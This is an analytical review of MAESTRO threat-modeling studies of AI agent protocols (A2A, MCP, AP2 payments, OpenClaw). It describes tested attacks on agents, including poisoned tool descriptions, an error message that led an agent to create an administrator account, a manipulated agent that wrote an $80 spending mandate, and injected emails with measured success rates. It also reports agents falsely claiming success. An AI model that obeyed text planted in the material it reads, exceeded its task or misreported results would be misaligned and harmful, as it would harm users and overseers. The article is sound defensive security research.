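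| Layer | Threats | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Invented facts, erratic requests, prompt injection | Strict checks on the format of requests |
| L2 | Altered data, data theft | Filters that search replies for personal or secret data |
| L3 | Poisoned tool descriptions, misused tools, client impersonation, intercepted messages | Review and signing of tool descriptions |
| L4 | Break-ins on the server or host, floods of requests | Separate network zones, containers with few permissions |
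| L5 | Missing logs | Central logs that reveal tampering |
| L6 | Weak access control, unlawful disclosure of data | Short-lived access tokens for one tool |
| L7 | Fake servers | Cryptographic proof of a server's identity |

Tool poisoning gets the most detailed treatment. An attacker changes a tool's description or parameters so that the model does something harmful when it uses the tool, or merely considers using it. Narajala and Habler propose that a security team review each new tool, search its description for suspicious instructions, and compare the permissions it requests with its intended function. After approval, the team signs the description so that any later change causes a mismatch. It then runs the tool in an isolated environment and watches for unexpected network connections.

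This sequence would help the shop with the courier's MCP server, because the courier could change a tool after the shop had approved it. The shop could use the signature to detect a changed description, but not a change made only to the code on the courier's machine, so it would still have to watch the tool's behavior.

The format checks are a poor defense for L1 because a request can have the right format even if the model invented the order number in it. Narajala and Habler's threat list includes mistakes a model makes without an attacker, but their summary of threats and controls has no entry for them.

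The layer tags are little help in deciding where to look, since 12 of the 21 threats are in L3. They also differ from those in the A2A analysis, although Habler and Vineeth Sai Narajala worked on both in the same month. Hostile text is tagged L1 and L2 in an Agent Card but L3 in a tool description, and a fake server is tagged L4 in A2A but L7 in MCP. The attacks in each pair work in almost the same way, so a company that counted threats by layer across both protocols would get misleading totals.

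Narajala and Habler also drew on STRIDE, earlier research, the protocol's specification and known weaknesses in similar technology, so it is impossible to tell which threats they found through MAESTRO's layers. They describe their validation as "primarily conceptual and scenario-based" and say there was little public data on real attacks or on how well the controls work. They warn that the full set of controls requires considerable expertise and can slow a system down.

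### When agents write code to call tools

With ordinary MCP, the model requests one tool at a time, and every tool description and call result takes up space in the text the model reads. With many tools, little space remains for the task. Anthropic and Cloudflare have therefore introduced a method in which the model writes one program that calls all the tools it needs. The program runs in an isolated environment and returns only its final result to the model. If the program fails, the model reads the error message and writes a new version.

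Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared the two methods on a public set of test tasks. They chose ten of its 28 MCP servers, which covered subjects such as weather, unit conversion and scientific papers. They used 20 tasks that needed one server, ten that needed two and four that needed three. They ran each of the 34 tasks with both methods and with three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Three judges based on GPT-4o scored the results.

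The code-writing agents used fewer tokens and usually finished sooner. They completed most tasks in a single turn, while the ordinary agents often needed dozens. The quality of the results was similar, except on some three-server tasks where the program lacked a necessary step. An ordinary agent could have corrected course partway through those tasks.

The security problem is that results from tools can become part of the program. For instance, if a program builds a database command from text a tool returned, a malicious tool can return text that changes the command. In an ordinary agent, the text would first go to the model, which might also be fooled but wouldn't run it directly.

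Felendler and colleagues identified 16 classes of attack, sorted them by the stage of the agent's work at which they take effect, and assigned each class to one main layer.

| Layer | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | Hostile input leads the model to write harmful code |
| L2 | 2 | Instructions in file names; false values in results |
| L3 | 3 | Misleading tool names; altered permission data |
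| L4 | 3 | Escape from the isolated environment; exhausted memory |
| L5 | 1 | Error messages that steer the next version of the program |
| L6 | 3 | Hidden code that activates late; use of dangerous system functions |
| L7 | 3 | Tool output that changes the program; data theft |

They conclude that ordinary MCP concentrates risk in L1 and that writing code moves the main concerns to L3 and L6. Their numbers give this only limited support. L4 and L7 have as many classes as L3 and L6, and the study has no matching list for ordinary MCP for comparison. The nearest substitute is Narajala and Habler's list, which already had 12 threats in L3 and only three in L1.

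The prominence of L6 also depends on how Felendler and colleagues define it. Their definition includes inspecting generated code, so an attack that inspection should have caught gets an L6 tag even though the harmful code runs in L4. The claim is still right on the practical point that filtering the text that goes into the model is no longer enough, and that someone has to control what the program may do.

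### Four attacks on code-writing agents

In this study, unlike in the A2A and ordinary MCP analyses, Felendler and colleagues tested attacks. They built an MCP server for a database of people and the doors they may open, and tried one attack from each of the four stages of the agent's work, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

- A file among the tool definitions told the agent to reverse the user's condition. When a user asked who could open door C, the agent searched for people with access to other doors and reported success.
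- A tool's description told the agent to refresh its session immediately after connecting, which canceled the connection. The program failed, and the agent kept writing new versions with the same fault.
- A tool that should have returned Emma's passkey returned John's, so the program listed John's doors as hers.
- A tool raised an error whose message told the agent to create an administrator account with full access. The agent's next program did so before answering the user's question.

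Felendler and colleagues report that all four attacks succeeded at similar rates for both models, but they don't give the rates. The attack through the error message is the most serious. The agent stayed in its isolated environment and used only permitted tools, so stronger isolation wouldn't have helped.

The other results need more caution. The researchers describe the failing connection as an endless loop, but their own description of these agents includes a limit on retries, which would end it. They also classify the wrong passkey and the error message as threats only to code-writing agents. But an ordinary agent would probably also pass the wrong passkey to the next tool, and it reads error messages and could call the tool that creates accounts. The study describes no runs that settle the question.

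The study's tags place the four attacks in L2, L1, L7 and L3. The error message also closely matches the attack class in L5. None of the four belongs to L6, although the study's coverage table marks that layer as tested. L6 is one of the two layers that supposedly gained importance.

Felendler and colleagues then added defenses: a check of the code before it runs, isolation and limits while it runs, and a separate language model that checks the tool descriptions beforehand and the results afterward for suspicious instructions. These blocked all four attacks in every trial. The researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the defenses and could target the checking model, which reads the same hostile text as the agent.

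### A directory for agents

A registry would help the shop recognize the courier's genuine Agent Card, if the registry is trustworthy. In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) propose one modeled on the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. They published the design in May 2025 under OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

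An agent's name in this system consists of the protocol, the agent's identifier, its ability, its provider, its version and an optional extra label, as in `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`. To register, an agent sends its details and a request for a certificate. A registration authority checks who is behind the agent and whether the agent follows the registry's rules, and a certificate authority then issues the certificate.

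When another agent looks up the name, the service finds the matching record, checks its signature and certificate, and returns the address. The two agents then communicate directly.

Huang and colleagues used MAESTRO to analyze four threats to this design.

| Threat | Layers | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Agent impersonation | L7 | Each agent proves that it holds the private key for its certificate |
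| Registry poisoning | L2, L4, L6, L7 | Checks at registration, signed answers, restricted database access |
| Interception of messages | L4, L6 | Signed messages and encrypted connections |
| Denial of service | L4, L7 | Several copies of the service, limits on requests |

No threat has an L1 tag, although the registry stores Agent Cards and descriptions of MCP tools that models in other companies' agents may read. A registered company could put hostile instructions in its description and still pass every certificate check. The A2A analysis, which Habler, Huang and Narajala all worked on, had named the poisoned Agent Card as a threat a month earlier. The registry design includes a warning that the software reading these descriptions handles untrusted data, but its remedy is safer programming languages and thorough testing. These prevent crashes and break-ins but don't stop a model from following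 hostile instructions.

The most unusual threat in the paper is that anyone who runs the directory can see which abilities a company is searching for, and could infer its plans. For example, repeated searches for agents that handle customs declarations in Brazil might show that a shop is about to open there. Huang and colleagues discuss this threat outside the MAESTRO part and don't assign it a layer. They suggest relays that hide who is asking, and cryptographic methods that let the directory answer a query without learning what it was. Name squatting, where someone registers another company's name first, also appears outside the four threats.

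The paper links to a code repository, but its future work includes building and evaluating a working prototype, measuring its speed and mathematically verifying its security.

### What the layers added

A careful reading of the specifications alone would produce much of the A2A and MCP material. A reader of the early A2A rules could see that the client relies on a public file, the Agent Card, and would ask who could forge it. Replay, stolen tokens and fake servers are familiar problems for any web service. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a review of A2A that acknowledges a Google coordination team, also begins with authentication and the Agent Card.

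The poisoned card is the best candidate for a threat that MAESTRO helps find. A specification describes the card as data, so an engineer might check only its format. An analyst working through L1 has to ask what the model will do with it. But security researchers already knew that hostile tool descriptions could mislead a model, and the same question was not asked about the agent directory. In the study of code-writing agents, the stages of the agent's work seem to have guided the search more than the layers did, because at each stage the analyst can see what new text enters and who supplied it.

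Other ways of sorting threats draw attention to different ones. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) sort MCP threats by who causes the harm: outsiders who plant instructions in data, suppliers of malicious servers, and the agent itself when it discloses secrets while trying to be helpful. They also describe real cases, such as an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every message to its operator. In another leak they describe, an agent reads hostile instructions in one system, fetches private data from a second and sends it out through a third. Narajala and Habler's list includes prompt injection and data theft but doesn't connect them in this way.

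The layers can also hide a connection between the two protocols. Habler and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit weak A2A authentication to reach MCP tools without permission. Both protocols belong to L3, so an analyst who looked only for threats that cross layers would miss this one. They give the warning in their discussion of how the protocols fit together, not among the ten threats.

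None of the five analyses included a second team's review of the same protocol without MAESTRO, so nobody knows how many of these threats an ordinary review would have missed. Only Felendler and colleagues report testing any of their threats with attacks, and they tested four of 16 on a server they built for the purpose. Huang and Habler list security testing of A2A systems as a next step.

The group of people involved is also small, and includes Huang, who created MAESTRO, and Habler, who co-leads OWASP's work on agent security. The code-writing study comes closest to an outside trial, since its five authors, all at Ben-Gurion University, include Habler but not Huang.

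## MAESTRO applied to agent payments, and compared with STRIDE

An agent that spends money has to prove that its owner allowed the purchase. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to provide that proof, and it works alongside A2A and MCP. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which lets an agent buy things while its owner is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for passkeys (The Paypers, *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*). The alliance's payments working group, which has chairs from Mastercard and Visa, will review and develop it (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026).

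Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used MAESTRO to build a threat model of version 0.2. Unlike the analysts of A2A and MCP, they also scored their threats for risk, attacked a test system they built, and compared their list of threats with one produced by STRIDE. Neither Huang nor Habler is an author, so the study is a more independent test of the method.

### How AP2 records a buyer's consent

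The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and builds the order, and the merchant sells them. The credential provider supplies the means of payment, such as a card token, and the merchant's payment processor makes the charge. The trusted surface, which must not run on a language model, is the screen where the buyer sees and approves the details. One company can play several roles.

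The buyer's consent takes the form of two signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the buyer authorized the order. A Payment Mandate proves to the credential provider and the payment companies that the buyer authorized the payment. When the buyer is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The shopping agent and the merchant assemble a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
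2. The agent fills in both mandates and puts the same hash, a fingerprint of the signed checkout, in each.
3. The trusted surface shows the buyer the contents and collects the buyer's approval, and the mandates receive their signatures.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a token for this payment.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and the payment processor makes the charge. Signed receipts go back to the agent.

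If someone raises the price after step 1, the hash no longer matches and the checks fail. For the same reason, a thief can't attach a stolen Payment Mandate to another order.

A buyer who plans to be away instead signs open mandates, which contain the agent's public key and limits such as a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees. When the agent later finds an offer, it signs closed mandates for that order with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the key is the one the buyer named and that the order is within the limits.

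AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", so it treats every model and agent as a potential attacker. It relies on signed limits to contain the damage, arguing that checks on those limits strictly bound the worst case even if the agent chooses badly.

### A valid signature on the wrong limits

The shopping agent writes the mandates that the buyer signs. Before writing them, it reads catalog pages, tool results and messages from the merchant's agent, and AP2 protects none of this text. A valid signature proves that the key holder approved certain fields and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the fields express what the buyer wanted.

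Aviv and colleagues demonstrate the gap with a buyer who asks for one camera costing no more than $50 and then leaves. The shopping agent consists of several sub-agents. One of them compares each proposed mandate with the buyer's request and is supposed to raise an alarm if the two differ. The attack has three parts, and it fails if any of them is missing:

- An update to the checking sub-agent's instructions has loosened its rule, so it accepts a difference when the circumstances seem to justify it.
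- The merchant's catalog claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorization, and that the payee will be known only at checkout.
- The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent's software copies this into the open Payment Mandate, which now has an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who gets the money.

The checking sub-agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no warning. The trusted surface presents the $80 as headroom for a $50 camera, and the buyer approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature and hash is valid.

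The buyer saw the $80 and agreed to it, but had already set a limit of $50 and had reason to expect a warning. The researchers stress that the attack doesn't depend on hiding any signed field. The attack also weakens the designers' argument about bounded losses, because the bound depends on the limits, and here a manipulated agent wrote them.

The researchers want the trusted surface to display the exact maximum, state plainly that the payee is unrestricted, and refuse any maximum above the buyer's limit. To do this, the surface needs the buyer's limit as a number. If a language model extracts that number from a chat message, an attacker can try to influence that step too, so it would be safer for the buyer to type the limit into the trusted surface.

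Attacks on the earlier version of AP2 worked in a similar way. Debi, Zhu and Gupta built a prototype shopping agent for *Whispers of Wealth* (2026). According to Aviv and colleagues' summary, malicious content could change how the agent ranked products and make it leak the user's data, despite the signed mandates.

### Five phases and five architectures

Aviv and colleagues divide each transaction into five phases according to what is happening to the mandates: preparing keys and identities, assembling the cart, authorizing the mandates, checking and using them, and keeping records for disputes. The phases don't always occur in that order. A buyer who will be away authorizes limits before the cart exists, and the agent authorizes the final order once the cart is assembled.

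The specification lets each company decide how to arrange its agents and tools. The researchers therefore define five architectures and count an architecture as separate only if it exposes a threat that the others don't.

| Architecture | Arrangement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | One shopping agent deals with one merchant agent | The baseline |
| A2 | Each side also has its own MCP server | Attacks through tools, confined to one side |
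| A3 | Each side splits its work among sub-agents | A bad sub-agent can mislead the others |
| A4 | A marketplace stands in front of several sellers | The seller behind a sale may not appear in the signed records |
| A5 | Both sides use the same MCP server | Whoever controls the server can influence buyer and seller at once |

A company that combines arrangements, such as sub-agents with separate MCP servers, gets the threats of both.

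The researchers describe each threat by who attacks, where, with what capability and for what goal. They define four kinds of attacker: the buyer, the merchant, the developers and operators of the software, and outsiders. The attacker can act on 11 surfaces, such as the shopping agent, the A2A channel or the stored receipts. Of the 18 capabilities, 14 are forms of access, such as holding a signing key or running an MCP server, and 4 are kinds of knowledge, such as knowing which model an agent uses. The six goals are unauthorized payment, changing what a mandate means, stretching an authorization beyond its scope, exposing private data, denying a genuine transaction, and blocking one.

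The resulting catalog has 48 threats, eight of which the researchers rate as high risk in at least one architecture. Huang's procedure has no step for comparing alternative designs of the same system, but the architectures make that comparison possible. A company deciding whether to share an MCP server with its merchants could use them to see what risks it would take on.

### One layer for each threat

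The analysis has written rules for assigning layers, which the A2A and MCP analyses lacked. A threat gets L1 only if it depends on how the model behaves. If a threat changes tool descriptions or settings, the analyst chooses L7, L3 or L2 depending on the object affected. The researchers classify poisoning the text an agent reads before signing as L1, because the attack exploits the model's response to that text, and poisoning an MCP tool's description as L7, because it changes the tool's metadata.

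Each of the eight high-risk threats has a single tag.

| Threat | Layer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| T-1 Context poisoning before signing | L1 | Hostile text shapes the contents of a mandate |
| T-23 Drift in a sub-agent's instructions | L1 | A new release weakens a check that depends on a prompt |
| T-4 Manipulated tool arguments | L3 | A tampered tool steers the agent's software |
| T-15 Confusion about the caller's role | L3 | A shared component can't tell which role is calling it |
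| T-29 Confusion between tool servers | L3 | A request goes to the wrong server because the tools' names look alike |
| T-34 Poisoned risk data | L6 | Payment companies trust fraud-risk fields that nobody signed |
| T-42 Failed separation of customers | L6 | A platform lets one merchant obtain another's payment data |
| T-27 Protocol downgrade | L7 | The agent accepts a look-alike extension and loses version 0.2's protections |

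The rules make the researchers' choices easier to follow, but two analysts using them could still put the same threat in different layers. Hostile text in a catalog and hostile text in a tool description both work because the model follows them, yet the first is tagged L1 and the second L7. The L1 rule doesn't prevent this, because it permits the L1 tag in some cases but doesn't require it. The L7 tag also conflicts with Narajala and Habler, who put poisoned tool descriptions in L3. T-23 is L1 under the rule, but the remedy is to control who can change the instructions, and the playbook based on OWASP's guide puts an agent's standing instructions in L3.

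The researchers also tag the surfaces, but these tags are less useful. The shopping agent's tag includes every layer except L5, so it hardly narrows the search.

Aviv and colleagues sort the threats in the catalog by what the attack corrupts, rather than by layer. This gives five families, covering for example the transaction's state or the authority behind a signature. They rejected sorting by phase, goal or capability because those groupings put unrelated faults together or split up identical ones. Within a family, smaller groups share a goal and a repair. The scheme, which was made for payments, has the same advantage as tagging a threat by the faulty component rather than the point of entry.

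### Risk scores and how they favor agentic threats

The researchers scored the threats with version 0.5 of AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for vulnerabilities in AI. It combines two numbers between 0 and 10. The base score comes from CVSS, the security industry's standard scale for rating software flaws, and reflects how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. The agentic score adds up ten properties: autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, unpredictable output, ability to modify itself, planning toward goals, awareness of context, and opacity. Each counts 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. The formula is:

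AIVSS = (base score + agentic score) / 2 × threat maturity × mitigation factor

The researchers set threat maturity at 0.97, the value for attacks demonstrated but not seen in real use, and the mitigation factor at 1, which means no countermeasures. For context poisoning before signing (T-1), the base score is 8.3. Four properties score 1 and five score 0.5, for a total of 6.5. The final score is (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, just inside the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

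Replaying a mandate (T-31) shows how the architecture affects the score. Under AP2, the shopping agent is not supposed to use an open mandate for a new purchase until it receives a signed rejection of the previous one. If a dishonest agent ignores this rule, the payment companies may refuse the overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

| Arrangement | Base score | Agentic score | AIVSS |
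|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reuses a mandate several times | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Several agents use the same mandate at once | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Only the factor for interaction between agents changes, from 0 to 1. Because of the averaging, one full factor can move the result by at most about half a point. But small judgments matter near a boundary. If the researchers had marked one more factor as partly present in the row with several agents, the score would have been 7.0, making replay the ninth high-risk threat.

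The averaging also gives replay a lower rating than context poisoning, even though replay has a higher base score. A threat with the maximum base score of 10 and no agentic properties would get 4.9, which is Medium. Theft of a buyer's signing key isn't among the eight high-risk threats, although the thief could sign mandates as the buyer, and the formula may be part of the reason. The ranking helps to show which risks are peculiar to agents, but it isn't enough on its own for a payment company to decide what to fix. The playbook's risk matrix has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the agentic factors.

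Huang (2026) had announced a newer version, 0.8, in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP's guide to that version includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. The distinction matters for sums like the one above because ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 put cases in order, but the step from absent to partial may not be as large as the step from partial to full, and a point of autonomy may not count for as much as a point of opacity.

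One person had assigned all the scores, so the researchers asked eight experts from universities and industry to score some of the threats again. Each expert rated 15 threats out of a sample of 25, filling in the individual factors without seeing or choosing a final band. The bands computed from their answers matched the original bands in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5%.

The statistics that correct for chance agreement are less uniform. Gwet's AC2 was 0.984 out of 1, with a narrow margin of error, though it gives generous partial credit when two raters choose neighboring bands. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802, but its 95% interval runs from 0.520 to 0.978, so the true agreement could be much weaker. The experts also received a ready-made description of the threat and its architecture. The study gives good reason to think that trained people will score a described threat similarly. It offers no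 evidence on whether they would assign the threat to the same MAESTRO layers, because the experts didn't assign layers.

### Attacks on a test system

No complete public AP2 system existed when the researchers did their work, and Google's published code covers only part of the protocol. They built their own test system for all five architectures and demonstrated five attacks that between them involve all eight high-risk threats. The camera purchase covers three. The others are, in outline:

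- A rival merchant on a shared platform runs a tool server with a misleading name, learns the details of live transactions, and uses them to make the credential provider act on its behalf.
- A small merchant obtains payment tokens that belong to another store's customers, because the platform keeps all its merchants' approvals in one store without recording whose they are.
- An attacker answers the shopping agent's search for a merchant with a look-alike extension address, and the transaction falls back to AP2 0.1.
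- A fraudster with a stolen card runs a shopping agent that reports a low fraud risk and a completed identity check, and the payment companies believe it.

All of these attacks succeed without a forged signature. The fraud-risk attack needs no language model, only an unsigned field that the receiving companies trust. A conventional reviewer who asked which fields the sender can change would have a good chance of finding it. The researchers describe the conditions and a remedy for each attack, but report no success rates or measurements of how well the remedies work. The paper doesn't demonstrate the other 40 threats, although the researchers planted some of them in the test system for a different purpose.

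The purpose was to test a scanner that looks for the catalog's threats in a company's code. One part checks code and settings, one uses a language model to compare how the different roles define the same transaction, and one runs trial attacks against a test copy. Aviv and colleagues call these parts layers, but they are unrelated to MAESTRO's seven layers. With all three running, the scanner found 14 of 18 planted weaknesses. The researchers also switched the parts off in turn and found that each part caught something the others missed.

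The scanner found only five of the nine weaknesses in which an attacker manipulates what a mandate means, but all nine of the others. One of the four it missed was context poisoning in a multi-agent system, the kind of system in the camera attack. A clean scan is therefore weakest as evidence against attacks on a mandate's meaning, which signatures don't prevent either. The researchers didn't measure false alarms and left that until public AP2 systems exist.

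### What STRIDE found and what it missed

Huang and Huang (2025) had already compared the two methods on AP2 in *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. They listed six STRIDE threats to the first version, one for each type, and then went through MAESTRO's layers to show what STRIDE misses. This produced 22 entries, including biased product choices, false memories of past carts, and agents that collude to raise prices.

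However, a STRIDE table with one line per type is a weak basis for comparison. Several of the 22 entries fit a STRIDE type easily. A fake merchant agent is spoofing, and altered audit logs are tampering. Huang and Huang acknowledge some of this overlap. They also report that AP2 cut the fraud rate from 2.1% to 1.15% in 10,000 simulated transactions, but they don't explain the simulation, and the figure would measure AP2's effect on fraud, not how well either method finds threats.

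Aviv and colleagues ran a more careful comparison using STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to list STRIDE threats from a system description. They ran it once per architecture with OpenAI's GPT-5.3, leaving MAESTRO's vocabulary and their own threats out of the descriptions. The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios. A different model, GPT-5.5, then compared every threat in the catalog with all 124. It marked a full match if the scenarios covered the affected part, the failure, its effect and the relevant conditions, and a partial match if they covered the core of the threat but missed some detail specific to AP2.

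| Family | What the attack corrupts | Threats | Full match | Partial match | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The context that gives a mandate its meaning | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Authority spoofing | The authority behind a signature | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | The software and identities AP2 relies on | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| State binding | The link between an approval and its transaction | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
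| Accountability | The evidence of who did what | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 48 | 19 | 13 | 16 |

STRIDE-GPT therefore found two thirds of the threats in the catalog at least in part, and 40% in full. All of the 124 scenarios matched something in the catalog, so the comparison turned up no threat that the researchers had missed.

The design of the comparison favors the catalog in several ways, so the result is a less clear win for MAESTRO than it looks. The catalog was one of the two lists being compared and also the standard for judging the other. A STRIDE scenario could count against the catalog only if it matched nothing in it, which is unlikely because partial matches were allowed. The catalog came from researchers who had studied the protocol in detail, while the STRIDE list came from one automated run per architecture, with no analyst to question or extend it. Further runs might have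 found more threats.

The checks on the judge were also one-sided, because they could lower STRIDE's score but not raise it. The researchers reviewed every match the model proposed and downgraded one of the 32, but they didn't review the 16 misses in the same way. Two outside annotators looked at the misses, but only to decide whether each was a valid threat and distinct from the matched ones. They worked from the catalog and the AP2 documents, not the STRIDE scenarios, so they couldn't have noticed if the judge had overlooked a scenario that described one of the 16. On the other hand, the descriptions given to STRIDE-GPT included the researchers' own phases and security requirements, which probably helped it.

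Even a flawless comparison would not have shown what MAESTRO's layers contributed, because the researchers also worked with phases, architectures, attackers, surfaces, capabilities and goals, any of which could have led them to the extra 16. The Cloud Security Alliance's official program, the MAESTRO Analyzer, could have separated these influences. The researchers excluded it because it relies on the framework behind their catalog and so wouldn't be an independent baseline. That is a fair reason for not using it as the baseline, but running it on the same five descriptions would have compared one automated method with another and shown how much of the catalog the layers yield by themselves.

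If STRIDE's problem were that it can't handle an agent's reasoning, as Huang's case suggests, the misses should be concentrated in semantic manipulation. STRIDE-GPT missed four of the ten threats there, but its other 12 misses are in other families. It did worst on accountability, missing four of seven threats, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six types. Accountability threats include gaps in audit trails and privacy rules that force a company to delete evidence, which would be problems for any payment system. Aviv and colleagues report the misses by family and not by name, so we can't tell exactly which threats STRIDE-GPT missed.

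STRIDE may not be the reason STRIDE-GPT found the six that it did. A recent language model's training data includes a lot about prompt injection, so the model may mention it under any heading. Similarly, a specialist who already knows the attack will find a place for it in either method, while a beginner may miss it with both.

### Using both methods

Bishop Fox works through three versions of an agent that books business flights. In the simplest, the agent only looks up approved vendors and employee profiles in an internal database. The firm considers STRIDE sufficient there, because replacing the agent with an ordinary program wouldn't materially change the threats. That is true of most of the threats it lists, but an ordinary program wouldn't follow an instruction typed into a vendor's record, and the model might. Even this version therefore needs one question about whether the model could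 obey text in the records it reads.

In the second version, the agent can call airlines' systems, read company policy and start approvals. Bishop Fox uses MAESTRO here and finds a threat for every layer. In L7, for example, the agent books a flight in the wrong year because it is cheaper, or a vendor uses a malicious prompt to trick it into choosing a more expensive one. The third version puts the agent into a large company. For this version, Bishop Fox brings back the actors and trust boundaries of traditional threat modeling, and distinguishes an employee who makes a typing error from a hostile person and from a vendor's manipulative AI, which might move costs from the fare into fees so that an expensive ticket looks cheap.

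The firm's examples also show why the methods can be used together. STRIDE's types mostly describe what an attack does, while MAESTRO's layers describe where it happens. The flight agent has permission to change the approval database, so an attacker could get it to grant an approval. Bishop Fox calls this both tampering and an L4 issue, and the playbook's threat card has a field for each label. A team could systematically consider all 42 combinations of the six types and seven layers. The layer labels are less consistent than the types, though, because earlier in the same article the firm puts excessive permissions that let the agent alter approvals in L6.

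According to *Securing Agentic AI*, STRIDE and PASTA can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. If STRIDE's types describe effects, this criticism is mostly about what the analyst's diagram includes. An analyst who draws the catalog, the tool results and the agent's memory as data flowing into the model will reach the same points with STRIDE as with MAESTRO, though MAESTRO's layers help the analyst remember to draw them.

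The camera purchase is harder to classify under STRIDE. The merchant wrote false claims in its own catalog, which it was entitled to edit. It didn't alter anyone else's data or pretend to be another company, and the buyer's signature was genuine. An analyst could reasonably call the attack elevation of privilege, because the merchant's sales text gained the power to set the buyer's spending limit. But this stretches a category that usually describes an ordinary user gaining an administrator's rights. MAESTRO doesn't settle the matter either, since L1 identifies where the failure occurred but not what kind it was. The most informative label is the one Aviv and colleagues devised for the protocol, which describes the attack as corrupting the context that gives the mandate its meaning.

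*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) deliberately stretches STRIDE's threat types. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data through queries, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a model past its safety rules. The researchers applied the method to a chatbot that read customers' emails and identified hostile instructions in the emails as a likely attack. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and the attacks succeeded 80% of the time. After they stripped formatting from the emails and marked them off as untrusted text, the rate fell to 15%.

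These figures measure the countermeasures more than the categories, and they come from one small model in a test setting. Redefining the types also narrows spoofing to the impersonation of a model's interface, so it no longer covers a fake merchant. Aviv and colleagues considered STRIDE-AI for their comparison but found no public materials that would let them reproduce its analyses. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz built their method on STRIDE, but they also divide an AI system into five layers of their own.

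Some specialists doubt that AI needs a new threat modeling method. The Security Table, an application security podcast hosted by Tarandach, Coles and Romeo, devoted an episode, *Decoding Mastro*, to Huang's post. The episode's description lists MAESTRO's practicality and its potential complexity for developers among the topics. In a later episode, the hosts objected to the idea that unpredictable AI systems need "an entirely new threat-modeling religion" and recommended understanding the existing one better.

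The AP2 study lends some support to their concern about complexity. Four attackers, 11 surfaces, 14 forms of access and six goals allow 3,696 combinations before the architecture is considered, and the researchers kept 48. A payments company may find that effort worthwhile. The developers of a small internal agent could instead draw a data-flow diagram that includes every source of text the model reads, and apply STRIDE to each flow. That would take an afternoon and cover many of the same threats. They could then use the seven layers to check for anything the diagram left out.

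## MAESTRO applied to agent software and to incidents disclosed in July 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. It can run commands on its owner's computer, read and write files, browse the web and remember earlier conversations. In February 2026, Huang published a MAESTRO threat model of the software in general. In May, a group of academic and industry researchers published a threat model of one person's use of OpenClaw, using a method called MATRA that starts from the harm a business could suffer.

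### Thirty-nine threats to OpenClaw

Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, went through the program's code layer by layer and listed 39 threats, 11 of which he rated critical.

| Layer | Threats | Critical | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 | 2 | Hidden instructions in a WhatsApp message |
| L2 | 6 | 3 | Login tokens in unencrypted files |
| L3 | 6 | 2 | A message that leads the agent to run harmful commands |
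| L4 | 6 | 2 | A control service open to the network |
| L5 | 5 | 0 | No alarm for unusual behavior |
| L6 | 6 | 1 | A setting that lets anyone message the agent |
| L7 | 5 | 1 | Plugins that run without a signature check |

Nearly every entry names the code concerned, which makes the list easier to use than the general one from 2025. For example, the agent receives commands through a service called the gateway, which by default accepts connections only from the same computer. If the owner opens the gateway to the network without requiring a login, anyone who can reach it can command the agent. The owner can check for this with one command, which runs OpenClaw's built-in security audit.

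Two of the L5 entries, on missing alarms and missing safety tests, cite no code because none exists. A layer checklist is good at exposing such gaps, which an analyst reading only the existing code could easily overlook. It is less good at grouping threats by remedy. Three of the 11 critical threats concern private files that other accounts on the computer may be able to read. One is listed in L1 and two in L2, though restricting those files to the owner would help with all three. Huang also gives each threat a single severity label without a separate likelihood, so a reader can't tell whether a "critical" threat is likely or only severe.

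Step 3 of the procedure produced one cross-layer chain. An attacker gets in through an exposed gateway (L4), alters stored conversations (L2) to mislead the model (L1), makes the agent start sub-agents (L3), and spreads to other agents (L7). The chain is plausible, but it begins with a setting that is off by default. A hostile message that leads straight to a harmful command is an easier attack. Huang calls it the most direct path to compromising the system, but describes it in the separate L1 and L3 entries rather than as a chain. Quiddity, an unsigned newsletter, points out that the analysis also left out an attack in which an agent could open a private page, save it to a file and send it to someone, with each step harmless by itself.

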